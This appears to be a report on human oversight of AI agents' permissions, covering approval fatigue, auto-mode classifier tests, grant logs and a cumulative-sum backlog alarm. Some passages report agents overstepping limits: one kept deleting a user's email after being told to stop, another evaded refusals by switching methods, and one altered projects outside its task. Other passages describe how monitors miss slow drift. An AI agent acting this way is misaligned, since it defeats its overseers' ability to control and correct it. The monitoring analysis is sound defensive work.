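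Users also take shortcuts that bypass approval without formally removing the requirement. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode that asks before running a command, but a user can write an "allow rule" that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is about as broad as the first, because an agent that can run any Python program can write one that deletes files or sends data out. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

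Even a user who reads every prompt can't judge some of them. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (a few reports involved both).

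### Two readings of growing autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the largest body of data on how people supervise an agent. It covers a period when Claude Code asked before each action by default.

| Measure | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions in which the user approved everything automatically | About 20%, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
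| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5%, among users with around 10 sessions | About 9%, among more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes, in autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes, in January 2026 |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The "longest" turns here are at the 99.9th percentile, so only one in 1,000 lasted longer. The median turn took around 45 seconds and hardly changed. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, as the number of users doubled and people returned to work after the holidays.

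These figures may mean that people become less vigilant as they get used to the agent. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and interrupt when something goes wrong. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that legally requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

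The rise in interruptions is the main evidence for Anthropic's reading, but it could have happened without closer watching. Someone who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can decline the action instead. If all the interruptions came from automatically approved sessions, and every session had the same number of turns, new users would have interrupted 25% of the turns in those sessions (5% divided by 20%) and experienced users 22.5% (9% divided by 40%). The first assumption is too strong, since people interrupt in other sessions too, but the calculation shows that interruptions can nearly double overall while people watch each automatically approved session no more closely.

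Users' most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most of these interruptions steer the work, so they are weak evidence of whether users would notice a dangerous command. Users might also notice one too late. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting her email anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

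Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and their results favour the first reading. If developers were replacing approval with other kinds of oversight, those who gave agents more autonomy should have used more safeguards. None of the 110 comparisons showed such a link. In 48 of 77 comparisons, more autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, though 57% said they followed the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The developers were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and Wu and colleagues treat the associations as exploratory.

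Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as reading secret files or connecting to the internet, without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and chance could easily explain the difference. An operator therefore can't assume that a team with strict code review is also checking what the agent does while it writes the code.

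Anthropic acknowledges that its findings may not carry over to other kinds of work. Software is unusually easy to supervise by watching and correcting, because people can test code before they release it. The shop has no equivalent test for an email that has already reached a customer.

### Habituation and normalisation of deviance

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps happening. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to a computer security warning after seeing it repeatedly. Permission prompts look alike, arrive often and rarely matter, all of which encourage habituation.

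The best field data on agents come from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people reviewing code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Over periods of up to seven months, the reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell during that time, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

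Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, pressure from a growing queue of work, and habituation. They lean towards habituation because the reviewers commented less, whereas reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents should have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before. This argument is weaker than it looks, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the researchers had no measure of whether the code had improved.

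Warning people about the danger doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also approved requests without close review more often than other developers did.

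Habituation affects individuals, but a group can also lower its standards together. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle disaster. Engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design didn't allow for. The shuttle returned safely each time, so the people responsible gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

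An approval step can weaken in much the same way. Someone in a hurry approves a few requests unread, nothing bad happens, and colleagues start doing it too. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that, under a three-hour deadline, they read nothing and shipped the result once it passed a test. The lack of consequences feels like evidence that reading was unnecessary. But if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who approves 500 unread has a 61% chance of encountering no dangerous ones.

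The surveys covered individuals, so it is uncertain whether whole teams of agent users have lowered their standards like this. The share of Claude Code users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A shifting norm could explain that growth, but so could personal convenience.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a figure often cited in writing on approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%. Neither figure shows that people have stopped paying attention, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval.

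Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and two people review them.

| Reviewer | Harmless requests rejected, out of 990 | Dangerous requests rejected, out of 10 | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 20 | 10 | 97% |
| Careless | 30 | 0 | 97% |

The two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one stops every dangerous request and the other stops none. The shop misread a similar figure in week 6, when it treated unchanged drafts as a reason to let the assistant send email. The drafts could have gone unchanged because they were good and carefully read, but they could just as easily have gone unchanged because the readers had given up checking them.

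Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do engage with some questions. But a user can reject a plan because they'd prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure attention to danger either. A change in approval rates can be a warning sign, but testing whether reviewers catch dangerous requests requires giving them some dangerous requests to review.

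### People compared with a classifier

Anthropic ran such a test and published the results in August. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a paid coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

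Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a classifier model, instead of the user, decides whether each action is safe. The classifier caught 89% of the commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

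The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so having them check every command as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. An operator who wants a second layer of protection should consider one that fails on different cases, such as a sandbox, before adding a tired human reviewer.

The testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits habituation well, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized the timing of the swap. If it didn't, the sessions with many prompts may have included more people who click quickly.

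The experiment is good evidence that clicking through approval prompts gives people little protection. It's weaker evidence about engineers guarding their own company's database, because the testers had nothing to lose if the code broke. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably helped the classifier.

Yan's experiment shows that people can do much better in other conditions. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. They faced only 18 prompts, each in plain language that named the data, recipient or amount involved. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison with Anthropic's 13.6%,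 and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. Still, poor results from long sessions of technical prompts don't necessarily apply to other settings.

### Making automated approval the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that users had to switch on, and recommended running it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

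The strongest reason for the change is that users seldom reviewed actions carefully before it. Many had written rules that allowed almost any action, or had switched off the checks. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so the new default adds a check for such users. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The harm ratings also came from a model.

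In another test, outside evaluators made 720 prompt injection attempts against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against those models without it.

Anthropic has an interest in the decision because it sells access to the models. It says in its announcement that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours. It also reports that business customers using auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopt a new feature early may differ from the rest. Anthropic designed the tests and chose which results to publish. The results may still be right, and the company did stop charging most of the affected users for the classifier's extra computation, but an operator shouldn't treat the announcement as an independent assessment.

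Anthropic's engineers report that the classifier still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out cases nobody noticed, because it came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later.

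In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted a vague remark as consent. When one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The engineers wrote that auto mode wasn't a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August announcement still recommends that users review such changes themselves.

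Agents also work unattended for longer under automated approval, so a lower error rate per action doesn't guarantee less harm overall. In the August experiment, people missed 910 dangerous commands, almost eight times as many as the 116 the classifier missed. If auto mode led an agent to take more than eight times as many comparable actions, more dangerous actions would get through than under manual review. The 25% rise in output is far below that, but an agent that works all night instead of for an hour beside its user could reach it. Mistakes made overnight may also go unnoticed until morning.

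The new default removes both the approval requirement and the practical cap on how long a run can last. If it arrives through a software update, the organisation moves to a wider stage of access without anyone there assessing the evidence. Administrators can prevent this by fixing the mode in the settings they manage, so that it changes only when they decide it should.

### Approvals that people can keep up with

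Yan's experiment shows that asking for approval less often isn't enough to fix the problem. A third group of 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group that approved everything individually.

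The reason was that they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up, compared with 40% in the group without rules. The two groups saw different sets of prompts, so the rules may not have caused the whole difference. Still, an operator who already knows an action is unacceptable should forbid it, because "ask" leaves the decision to someone who will probably approve it.

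The decisions that remain should be few and worth a person's time. The shop could let the assistant look up a verified customer's order without asking, since software already restricts the lookup. It could then ask a person to review refunds in groups, much as the access budget in the previous section combined requests for 22 repositories into one message. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A system that asks mainly about these would be asking when people are more likely to check carefully. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because the user may have given those approvals out of fatigue.

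The information on the approval screen should come from records that the agent can't write to. An agent that has misunderstood its task, or is following an attacker's instructions, will give a reason that supports the action it requests. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations before passing a request to its classifier, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve it. Human approvers need similar protection. For a refund, the shop's screen should take the amount paid, the delivery status and any earlier refunds directly from the order database, and show the agent's explanation separately, if at all.

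For commands, the most useful record is of what they do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that first runs each command in a sandbox with no network connection and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A separate model compares this record with the user's request, then either keeps the changes or has the system restore the earlier state. This catches effects that aren't visible in the command's text. The same command to clear out old files can delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another, depending on a file that the prompt doesn't show.

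In a test of 682 tasks, this system allowed harm in 6.7%, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode with another company's model as its classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold. The method also can't reverse anything that leaves the sandbox, such as a payment or an email. But a human approver could use the same kind of record, and some evidence suggests this would help. Developers in the other survey who inspected the exact changes to code were less likely to let through four risky types of action, including destructive commands.

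A person who approves a plan answers one substantial question instead of dozens of small ones. The shop's manager might approve refunds of up to £20 each for 40 named customers whose parcels were on a lost lorry, and could check this against the delivery records in a few minutes. The approval limits the agent only if software enforces it, by refusing a 41st customer or a refund of £25. Salerno and colleagues describe a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace to work on one project, and found that it had changed other projects too. A plan that named the project would have helped only if software had kept the agent out of the others.

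Plans go out of date as work proceeds, so the agent needs defined points where it must stop and ask again, such as before an irreversible step or when the facts differ from what the person approved. The person should also be able to reject a whole approach, not only a single action. If a refusal applies only to one command, an agent can try a different command with the same effect, and the software will treat it as a new request. Another practitioner refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different method. He couldn't tell whether the new method respected his refusals.

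## Measuring whether access is widening too fast

Access widens too fast when it grows faster than the operator can test, monitor and withdraw it, even if the operator decides each request carefully. Suppose the shop needs three weeks to test a new permission to change data, two days to set up an alert for its misuse, and an afternoon to practise switching it off. Testing takes the longest, so the shop can keep up with about one such permission every three weeks. A bank with a full-time testing team might keep up with three a week. The number of grants in a month is therefore useful mainly when compared with how many the operator can check in that time.

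### The grant log

That comparison requires a log of every grant. The points in each entry are the weights from the access budget: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The shop's entry for week 6, when it let the assistant send email, could look like this:

| Field | The shop's entry | What the field is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | The assistant's own account; requested by the support manager; approved by the mail administrator | Separating the agent's actions from its users' actions, and finding someone who can justify the grant |
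| What | Send email from the support address, 3 points | Adding up total access |
| Why | Staff send nearly all its drafts unchanged | Checking later whether the reason was good and still applies |
| Expiry | None | Finding access that will continue until somebody remembers it |
| Model version | The model's name and release date, with the versions of its instructions and tools | Finding grants that nobody has tested since an upgrade |

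The shop should also record when someone finishes checking the permission, and when it ends.

Many organisations would struggle to fill in the "who" field. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 68% of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security company Aembit, couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. One cause is shared accounts, which 43% used for agents. Another is that agents use the login of whoever built them. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) reports that Nudge Security, which monitors the software its customers use, found this often enough to warn that "your logs show the employee, not the agent".

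The approver's name is often missing too. In a survey published in September by the identity-security company Delinea (2026), only 36% of IT leaders said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data to the person who authorised it. The reason for an action can be even harder to recover. An earlier Delinea (2026) survey of over 2,000 IT decision-makers found that 80% of organisations couldn't always understand why a non-human account, such as an agent's, had performed a privileged action.

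An expiry date ends access that people have forgotten about, but it can cause an outage if nobody knows it's coming. A network administrator quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* described a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential. Nobody noticed the problem until systems failed, and it took a long time to trace because the company kept almost no records for non-human accounts. The log should produce a warning before each expiry, so that the owner can renew the grant or let the work stop safely.

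The log also has to match the access actually granted. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles* reports that 34% of IT leaders in Delinea's September survey said their organisation's latest grant to an AI tool was made by a business team without oversight or an employee without formal approval. A log that depends on people filling in a form may miss such grants. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends automatic alerts as soon as an agent's permissions change.

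### Seven indicators

Suppose nobody at the shop noticed in week 7 that the assistant could leak customers' data. The assistant kept its permission to send email, and the shop also let it issue refunds in week 8, change delivery addresses in week 9, and edit customer records in week 10. In week 11, to save the support manager some routine work, the shop let it manage the accounts and settings of the whole support system.

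An operator can calculate seven indicators from the log, the activity records and the inventory.

| Indicator | Formula | What it shows | How it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted access held | Sum of the weights of all current permissions | How much the agent can do today | Leaves out unlisted permissions; treats nine permissions to read as equal to one to administer |
| Grants minus withdrawals | Points granted − points withdrawn or expired, per month | How fast total access is growing | Can be zero while dangerous permissions replace harmless ones of the same weight |
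| Share of permissions used | Points used in the past 90 days ÷ points held | How much access may be unnecessary | The agent may use powers it doesn't need, or need unused ones next month |
| Share of grants without expiry | Current grants with no end date ÷ all current grants | How much access will continue by default | Improves if people enter distant dates or renew automatically |
| Distance to a forbidden combination | Fewest further grants that would complete one | Whether the next grant could be dangerous | Covers only known combinations; ignores how many routes lead to each |
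| Approval rate and decision time | Requests approved ÷ requests decided; median time from opening a request to deciding it | Whether reviewers are getting hasty | Careful and careless reviewers can have the same rate; omits requests that bypass review |
| Time to notice out-of-scope access | Median time from the access until somebody notices | How long misuse could continue | Omits everything that nobody noticed |

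By week 11 the assistant has nine listed permissions, worth 25 points. The list omits the permission to write ticket notes, which would add 3 points to the total from the start.

Weighting also matters for the share of permissions used. Suppose the assistant has used every permission except those for changing addresses and managing the support system. It has used seven of its nine permissions, or 78%, but these account for only 13 of its 25 points, or 52%. The simple count doesn't show that the most powerful permission is unused.

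A low share of permissions in use is a reason to ask whether the rest are needed before removing them. AWS recommends that software look for unused permissions and that people then judge whether upcoming work needs them. For example, an assistant that uses the sales archive only for a yearly stock report will appear not to need it for eleven months. A high share is also weak evidence of need, since many of the agents Yang and colleagues tested used powerful tools when ordinary ones would have worked.

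Grants minus withdrawals can understate how much access has widened when an operator uses leases. If an agent leases write access every morning and returns it every evening, the monthly change is zero, even though the agent had write access all day. The operator can avoid this by recording the highest total held during the month as well as the total at the end.

None of the shop's seven grants has an expiry date, so the share without one is 100%. This isn't unusual. In a 1Password survey, 40% of developers said they gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of the IT and security leaders in Delinea's September survey had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended.

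Approval rates also leave out people who bypass the process. In the same Delinea survey, 76% of employees outside IT said they had at some point bypassed the required approval for using AI at work. Suppose staff submit 100 requests, of which reviewers approve 80, and connect another 60 tools without asking. The logged approval rate is 80%, but 140 of the 160 attempted connections, or 87.5%, went ahead. Stricter review could lead more staff to bypass the process, and the approval rate would then cover a smaller share of attempted connections.

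Combining the seven indicators into a single score would be a mistake, because the shop could improve its score by adding expiry dates while the assistant could still send a stranger someone else's order history.

### The unchecked backlog

None of these indicators compares new access with the operator's ability to check it. The unchecked backlog does. It's the weighted amount of access that the operator has granted but not yet tested or reviewed:

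Bₜ = max(0, Bₜ₋₁ + gₜ − c)

Here Bₜ is the backlog at the end of week t, gₜ is the weight of the access granted that week, and c is the weight that reviewers can check in a week. Checking a permission includes testing it, confirming that its alert works and trying to withdraw it, so the slowest of these jobs determines c. The max keeps the backlog from falling below zero, because reviewers can't use spare time in March to check access granted in June.

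The shop's reviewers need three weeks to check a permission to change data, which counts as 3 points, so they can check 1 point a week. They had checked the assistant's first 2 points before it started, so the backlog begins at zero. The shop sets an alarm for any backlog above 4 points.

| Week | New permission | Points granted | Access held | Backlog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Read help articles and incoming mail | (2 at the start) | 2 | 0 |
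| 1 | None | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Read customer records | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | None | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | Read order history | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | None | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | Send mail | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 7 | None | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | Issue refunds | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 9 | Change delivery addresses | 3 | 13 | **5** |
| 10 | Edit customer records | 3 | 16 | 7 |
| 11 | Manage the support system | 9 | 25 | 15 |

Suppose the shop also checks for forbidden combinations and flags any single grant above 3 points. The combination check raises an alarm in week 6, when the AI gains permission to send mail, which completes a route by which a stranger can steal data. The backlog is only 2 at that point, too low to trigger the backlog alarm.

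The grant that sets off the backlog alarm in week 9 is no bigger than those in weeks 6 and 8, and each of the three might look reasonable to the person approving it. But the shop granted 9 points in four weeks, and its reviewers could check only 4 points in that time.

The rule against large grants doesn't raise an alarm until week 11. By then the assistant holds 25 points, and the reviewers would need 15 weeks without new grants to catch up. If the shop had stopped granting access in week 9, the assistant would have held 13 points, and five weeks would have been enough.

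Withdrawing unchecked permissions reduces the backlog, as does stopping new grants. If the reviewers work in order, they won't have started on the permission to change delivery addresses by the end of week 9. Withdrawing it then immediately cuts the backlog from 5 points to 2. Withdrawing a permission they've already checked reduces the total access held but not the backlog.

An operator who grants new access only after someone has tested it should have almost no backlog. But the shop's reviewers finish checking the permission to send mail in week 8, two weeks after the assistant began to use it. Granting access before checking it seems to be common. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers for the security company Illumio, in which 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

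The value of c is the easiest part of the formula to get wrong. If a reviewer clicks through five permissions in an afternoon, c looks high and the backlog falls because the checking got worse. The operator should subtract only checks that left evidence, such as a test result or a record of an alert drill, so c is zero in a week when the reviewer is on holiday.

A model upgrade can also create a backlog, even if the shop grants no new permissions. If the shop switches to a stronger model in week 12, all 25 points need another check, which would take 25 weeks at 1 point a week. The shop could start with the permissions that can do the most damage, or withdraw some before the upgrade so that there are fewer to check. It can tell which permissions still need checking from the model version in the log.

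### A method borrowed from factories

Factories have long used the same formula to detect when a machine has begun to drift. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a page of documentation for statistical software, gives the version for upward shifts:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (zₜ − k))

A worker might weigh a few cereal boxes every hour. Then zₜ is how far the boxes' average weight lies above the target, measured in standard errors, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total S is called a cumulative sum, or cusum. When it exceeds a limit h, the worker investigates the machine.

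| In the factory | For an agent's access |
| --- | --- |
| zₜ, this hour's deviation from the target | gₜ, the points granted this week |
| k, the allowance for ordinary variation | c, the points that reviewers can check in a week |
| h, the limit for S | The alarm threshold, 4 points |

Baron and Malov (2025), in *Practical properties of the CUSUM process*, explain that the formula also describes a queue. The number of passengers at a bus stop rises as people arrive, falls when a bus picks some up, and returns to zero if the bus has room for everyone. In the shop, the passengers are points of unchecked access and the reviewers are the bus. The shop can therefore use the backlog both to track work waiting for review and to detect unusual growth.

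Baron and Malov also give an equivalent form of the cusum, as the largest excess over any run of periods ending in the present one, which shows why the method works well on gradual growth. In week 9 the relevant run is weeks 6 to 9, when grants exceeded capacity by 9 − 4 = 5 points. A manager who looked only at weekly totals would have seen no more than 3 points at a time, and one who looked at monthly totals could have missed a burst that began halfway through one month and ended halfway through the next. The cusum covers every starting week, so the manager doesn't have to choose one.

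Ewan Page introduced the method for detecting changes, and later researchers proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, it minimises the worst-case average delay before an alarm. The proof doesn't apply to the shop's backlog, because it assumes that each number in the sum comes from comparing how likely an observation is before and after a change, and that whoever uses the method knows both sets of probabilities. People decide on grants, and they may cluster them before a product launch or hold back a request until the backlog is low.

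Factories can also choose k more freely. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best value for detecting an increase of a given size is half that increase. If the shop normally granted half a point a week and wanted to detect a rise to 2.5 points, the formula would set the allowance halfway between them, at 1.5. But its reviewers can check only 1 point a week, so this allowance would leave up to half a point of unchecked access out of the backlog every week. For a backlog, c has to be the reviewers' real capacity, and the operator can adjust only the alarm threshold.

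### Growth too slow for the backlog

Suppose that every week for a year, the shop gives the assistant one new permission to read something. Each permission adds 1 point, and the reviewers check 1 point a week. The backlog stays at zero, yet the assistant gains 52 points and ends the year with 54.

The calculation is right in that the reviewers have kept up, but they checked each permission by itself. A new permission in week 2 can combine with three others, while a new permission in week 52 can combine with 53. After a year there are 1,431 possible pairs, and checking 1 point a week could not cover them. The closure calculation can search quickly for known dangerous combinations, but people have to look for the unknown ones. A stolen credential also does more damage when it opens 54 things instead of two, however well someone tested each of them.

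Total access therefore needs its own cap. With a cap of 20 points, the shop would have to refuse the new permission in week 19 or withdraw another first. The same cap would have blocked the 9-point grant in week 11 of the earlier example, but not the grant in week 9. The cap and the backlog alarm catch different problems, so an operator needs both.

The cap could start at the total access the operator examined as a whole when it approved the current stage, plus a small margin. Anyone who wants to raise the cap should have to repeat that examination. If the support manager can raise the cap whenever a request would exceed it, it will rise with the assistant's access instead of limiting it.

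### Fixed and rolling baselines

Many monitoring tools compare today's value with recent history instead of with a cap. Statisticians call the comparison level a baseline, a word also used in a different sense for the access an agent holds at rest. A fixed baseline stays the same until someone changes it, while a rolling baseline is recalculated from recent data, for example as the average of the previous eight weeks.

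In the year of slow growth, suppose an alarm goes off if access exceeds the baseline by more than 5 points.

| Week | Access held | Rolling baseline | Excess over it | Fixed baseline | Excess over it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 26 | 28 | 23.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 26 |
| 52 | 54 | 49.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 52 |

The rolling baseline rises by 1 point a week, as access does, so the excess is always 4.5 points and the alarm never goes off. With the fixed baseline, the alarm goes off in week 6. A percentage rule would make the rolling baseline even less useful, because the 4.5-point excess falls from 82% of the baseline in week 8 to 9% in week 52.

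Factory charts normally use a fixed baseline. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives a worked example that compares measurements with a known mean of 50 and a known standard deviation of 5. But an operator can lose this protection by accepting a default setting. According to the instructions for SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, a spreadsheet tool, the target is optional, and the software uses the average of the data if the user leaves it blank. For the year of slow growth, that average is 28 points, so the software would use 28 as the target even though the shop approved only 2 at the start.

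A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. If the assistant's job changes, the alarm keeps sounding for access that the shop examined and approved, and people learn to ignore it. The shop can reset the baseline when it approves a new stage, and log who approved the stage and why.

In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose a more automatic version for agents' behaviour. Their system records which tools an agent normally uses for each goal, and treats a change in tool use as suspicious if the goal has stayed the same. It adopts a new baseline only when a declared change of goal matches a consistent pattern of behaviour. However, it also uses sliding windows, with thresholds that depend on how much the agent's behaviour has varied. An agent that slowly became more erratic could therefore widen the range that the system accepts.

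Wang and colleagues report that the whole system detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 scenarios. This is weak evidence about real deployments, because versions of Google's Gemini model generated the scenarios and judged the results. The scenarios were also designed to contain violations, so the very low false alarm rate doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would get in an ordinary month.

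### Setting the alarm and the review schedule

A lower threshold detects a faster pace sooner but produces more false alarms. In SigmaXL's example, a factory chart with a limit of 4 detects a small shift sooner than one with a limit of 5 but has more false alarms. Statisticians measure this trade-off by the average run length, which is the number of samples expected before an alarm. SAS recommends settings that make the average run length long while nothing has changed and short after a shift.

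The shop can calculate this for its backlog. Suppose every grant is worth 3 points and a normal week has a 1 in 6 chance of a grant. Grants then average half a point a week, well within the reviewers' capacity of 1 point. If the chance rises to 1 in 2, grants average 1.5 points a week and the reviewers fall behind. If the backlog starts empty, the average waits are as follows.

| Alarm when the backlog exceeds | Average wait at the normal pace | Average wait at triple the pace |
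| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 26 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 4 points | 93 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 6 points | 314 weeks | 12 weeks |

At the shop's threshold of 4, chance alone would cause an alarm about once every two years. Raising the threshold to 6 would make such alarms very rare, but detecting the faster pace would take about four weeks longer.

A false alarm about the backlog is less wasteful than one in a factory. If a few grants happen to fall close together, the reviewers are behind even though the pace hasn't changed, so it still makes sense to pause new grants until they catch up.

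False alarms become a bigger problem with many agents. An operator with 100 agents like this one would get about one a week. The operator could raise the alarm threshold for agents that only read public information and keep it low for agents that handle money or personal data.

After an incident, an operator may want the alarm to be more sensitive for a while. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* describes a way to do this called a head start, in which the sum begins above zero. Lucas and Crosier found in 1982 that a head start speeds up detection when something is wrong and has little effect when nothing is wrong. If the shop's backlog starts at 2 instead of 0, the average wait for an alarm falls from 8 weeks to 6 at triple the pace, but only from 93 weeks to 87 at the normal pace.

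Alarms respond to new grants, but old permissions also need regular review because the reasons for them can disappear. AWS advises operators to review high-risk agents more often than low-risk ones, and warns against reviewing only once a year or only after an incident. It also recommends dealing with automated findings every week, since software can otherwise list many excess permissions that nobody removes.

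An operator can use the weights to set the review schedule. A permission that becomes unnecessary at a random time remains, on average, for half the interval between reviews. With weekly reviews, an unnecessary administrative permission therefore adds an average of 9 × ½ = 4.5 point-weeks of exposure. Reviewing write permissions every three weeks and read permissions every nine weeks gives the same 4.5 for each. Because the weights don't account for confidentiality, an operator should review access to sensitive records more often than this.

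Wang and colleagues base the amount of monitoring on the agent's design instead. They score the agent from 0 to 3 on twelve criteria, including how far ahead it plans, whether it can set its own goals and how much it remembers, then divide the total by 36. Agents above 0.75 go into the highest of four tiers. The criteria are useful, but none of them measures how sensitive the data the agent handles is. A simple program that copies salary records to a public folder would score close to zero. The AWS approach, which is based on the breadth of an agent's permissions and whether it can change important data, would be better at identifying it.

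### What operators reported in 2026

Four surveys from 2026 asked organisations how well they could see and control their agents. The sponsors all sell security products and benefit from alarming results, but the surveys are the broadest evidence available.

| Sponsor | Who answered | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delinea | 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees, in eight countries | 87% of the leaders said an AI tool had accessed sensitive data beyond its scope in the past year; 19% noticed the latest case as it happened |
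| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 84% said they could see how AI accessed data and systems; 49% said they could see and audit every action |
| 1Password | 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms | Agents touched about twice as much data as anyone had approved |
| Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders, surveyed by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) | 94% were confident that their agents had no excess access; 33% gave agents only the access their tasks needed |

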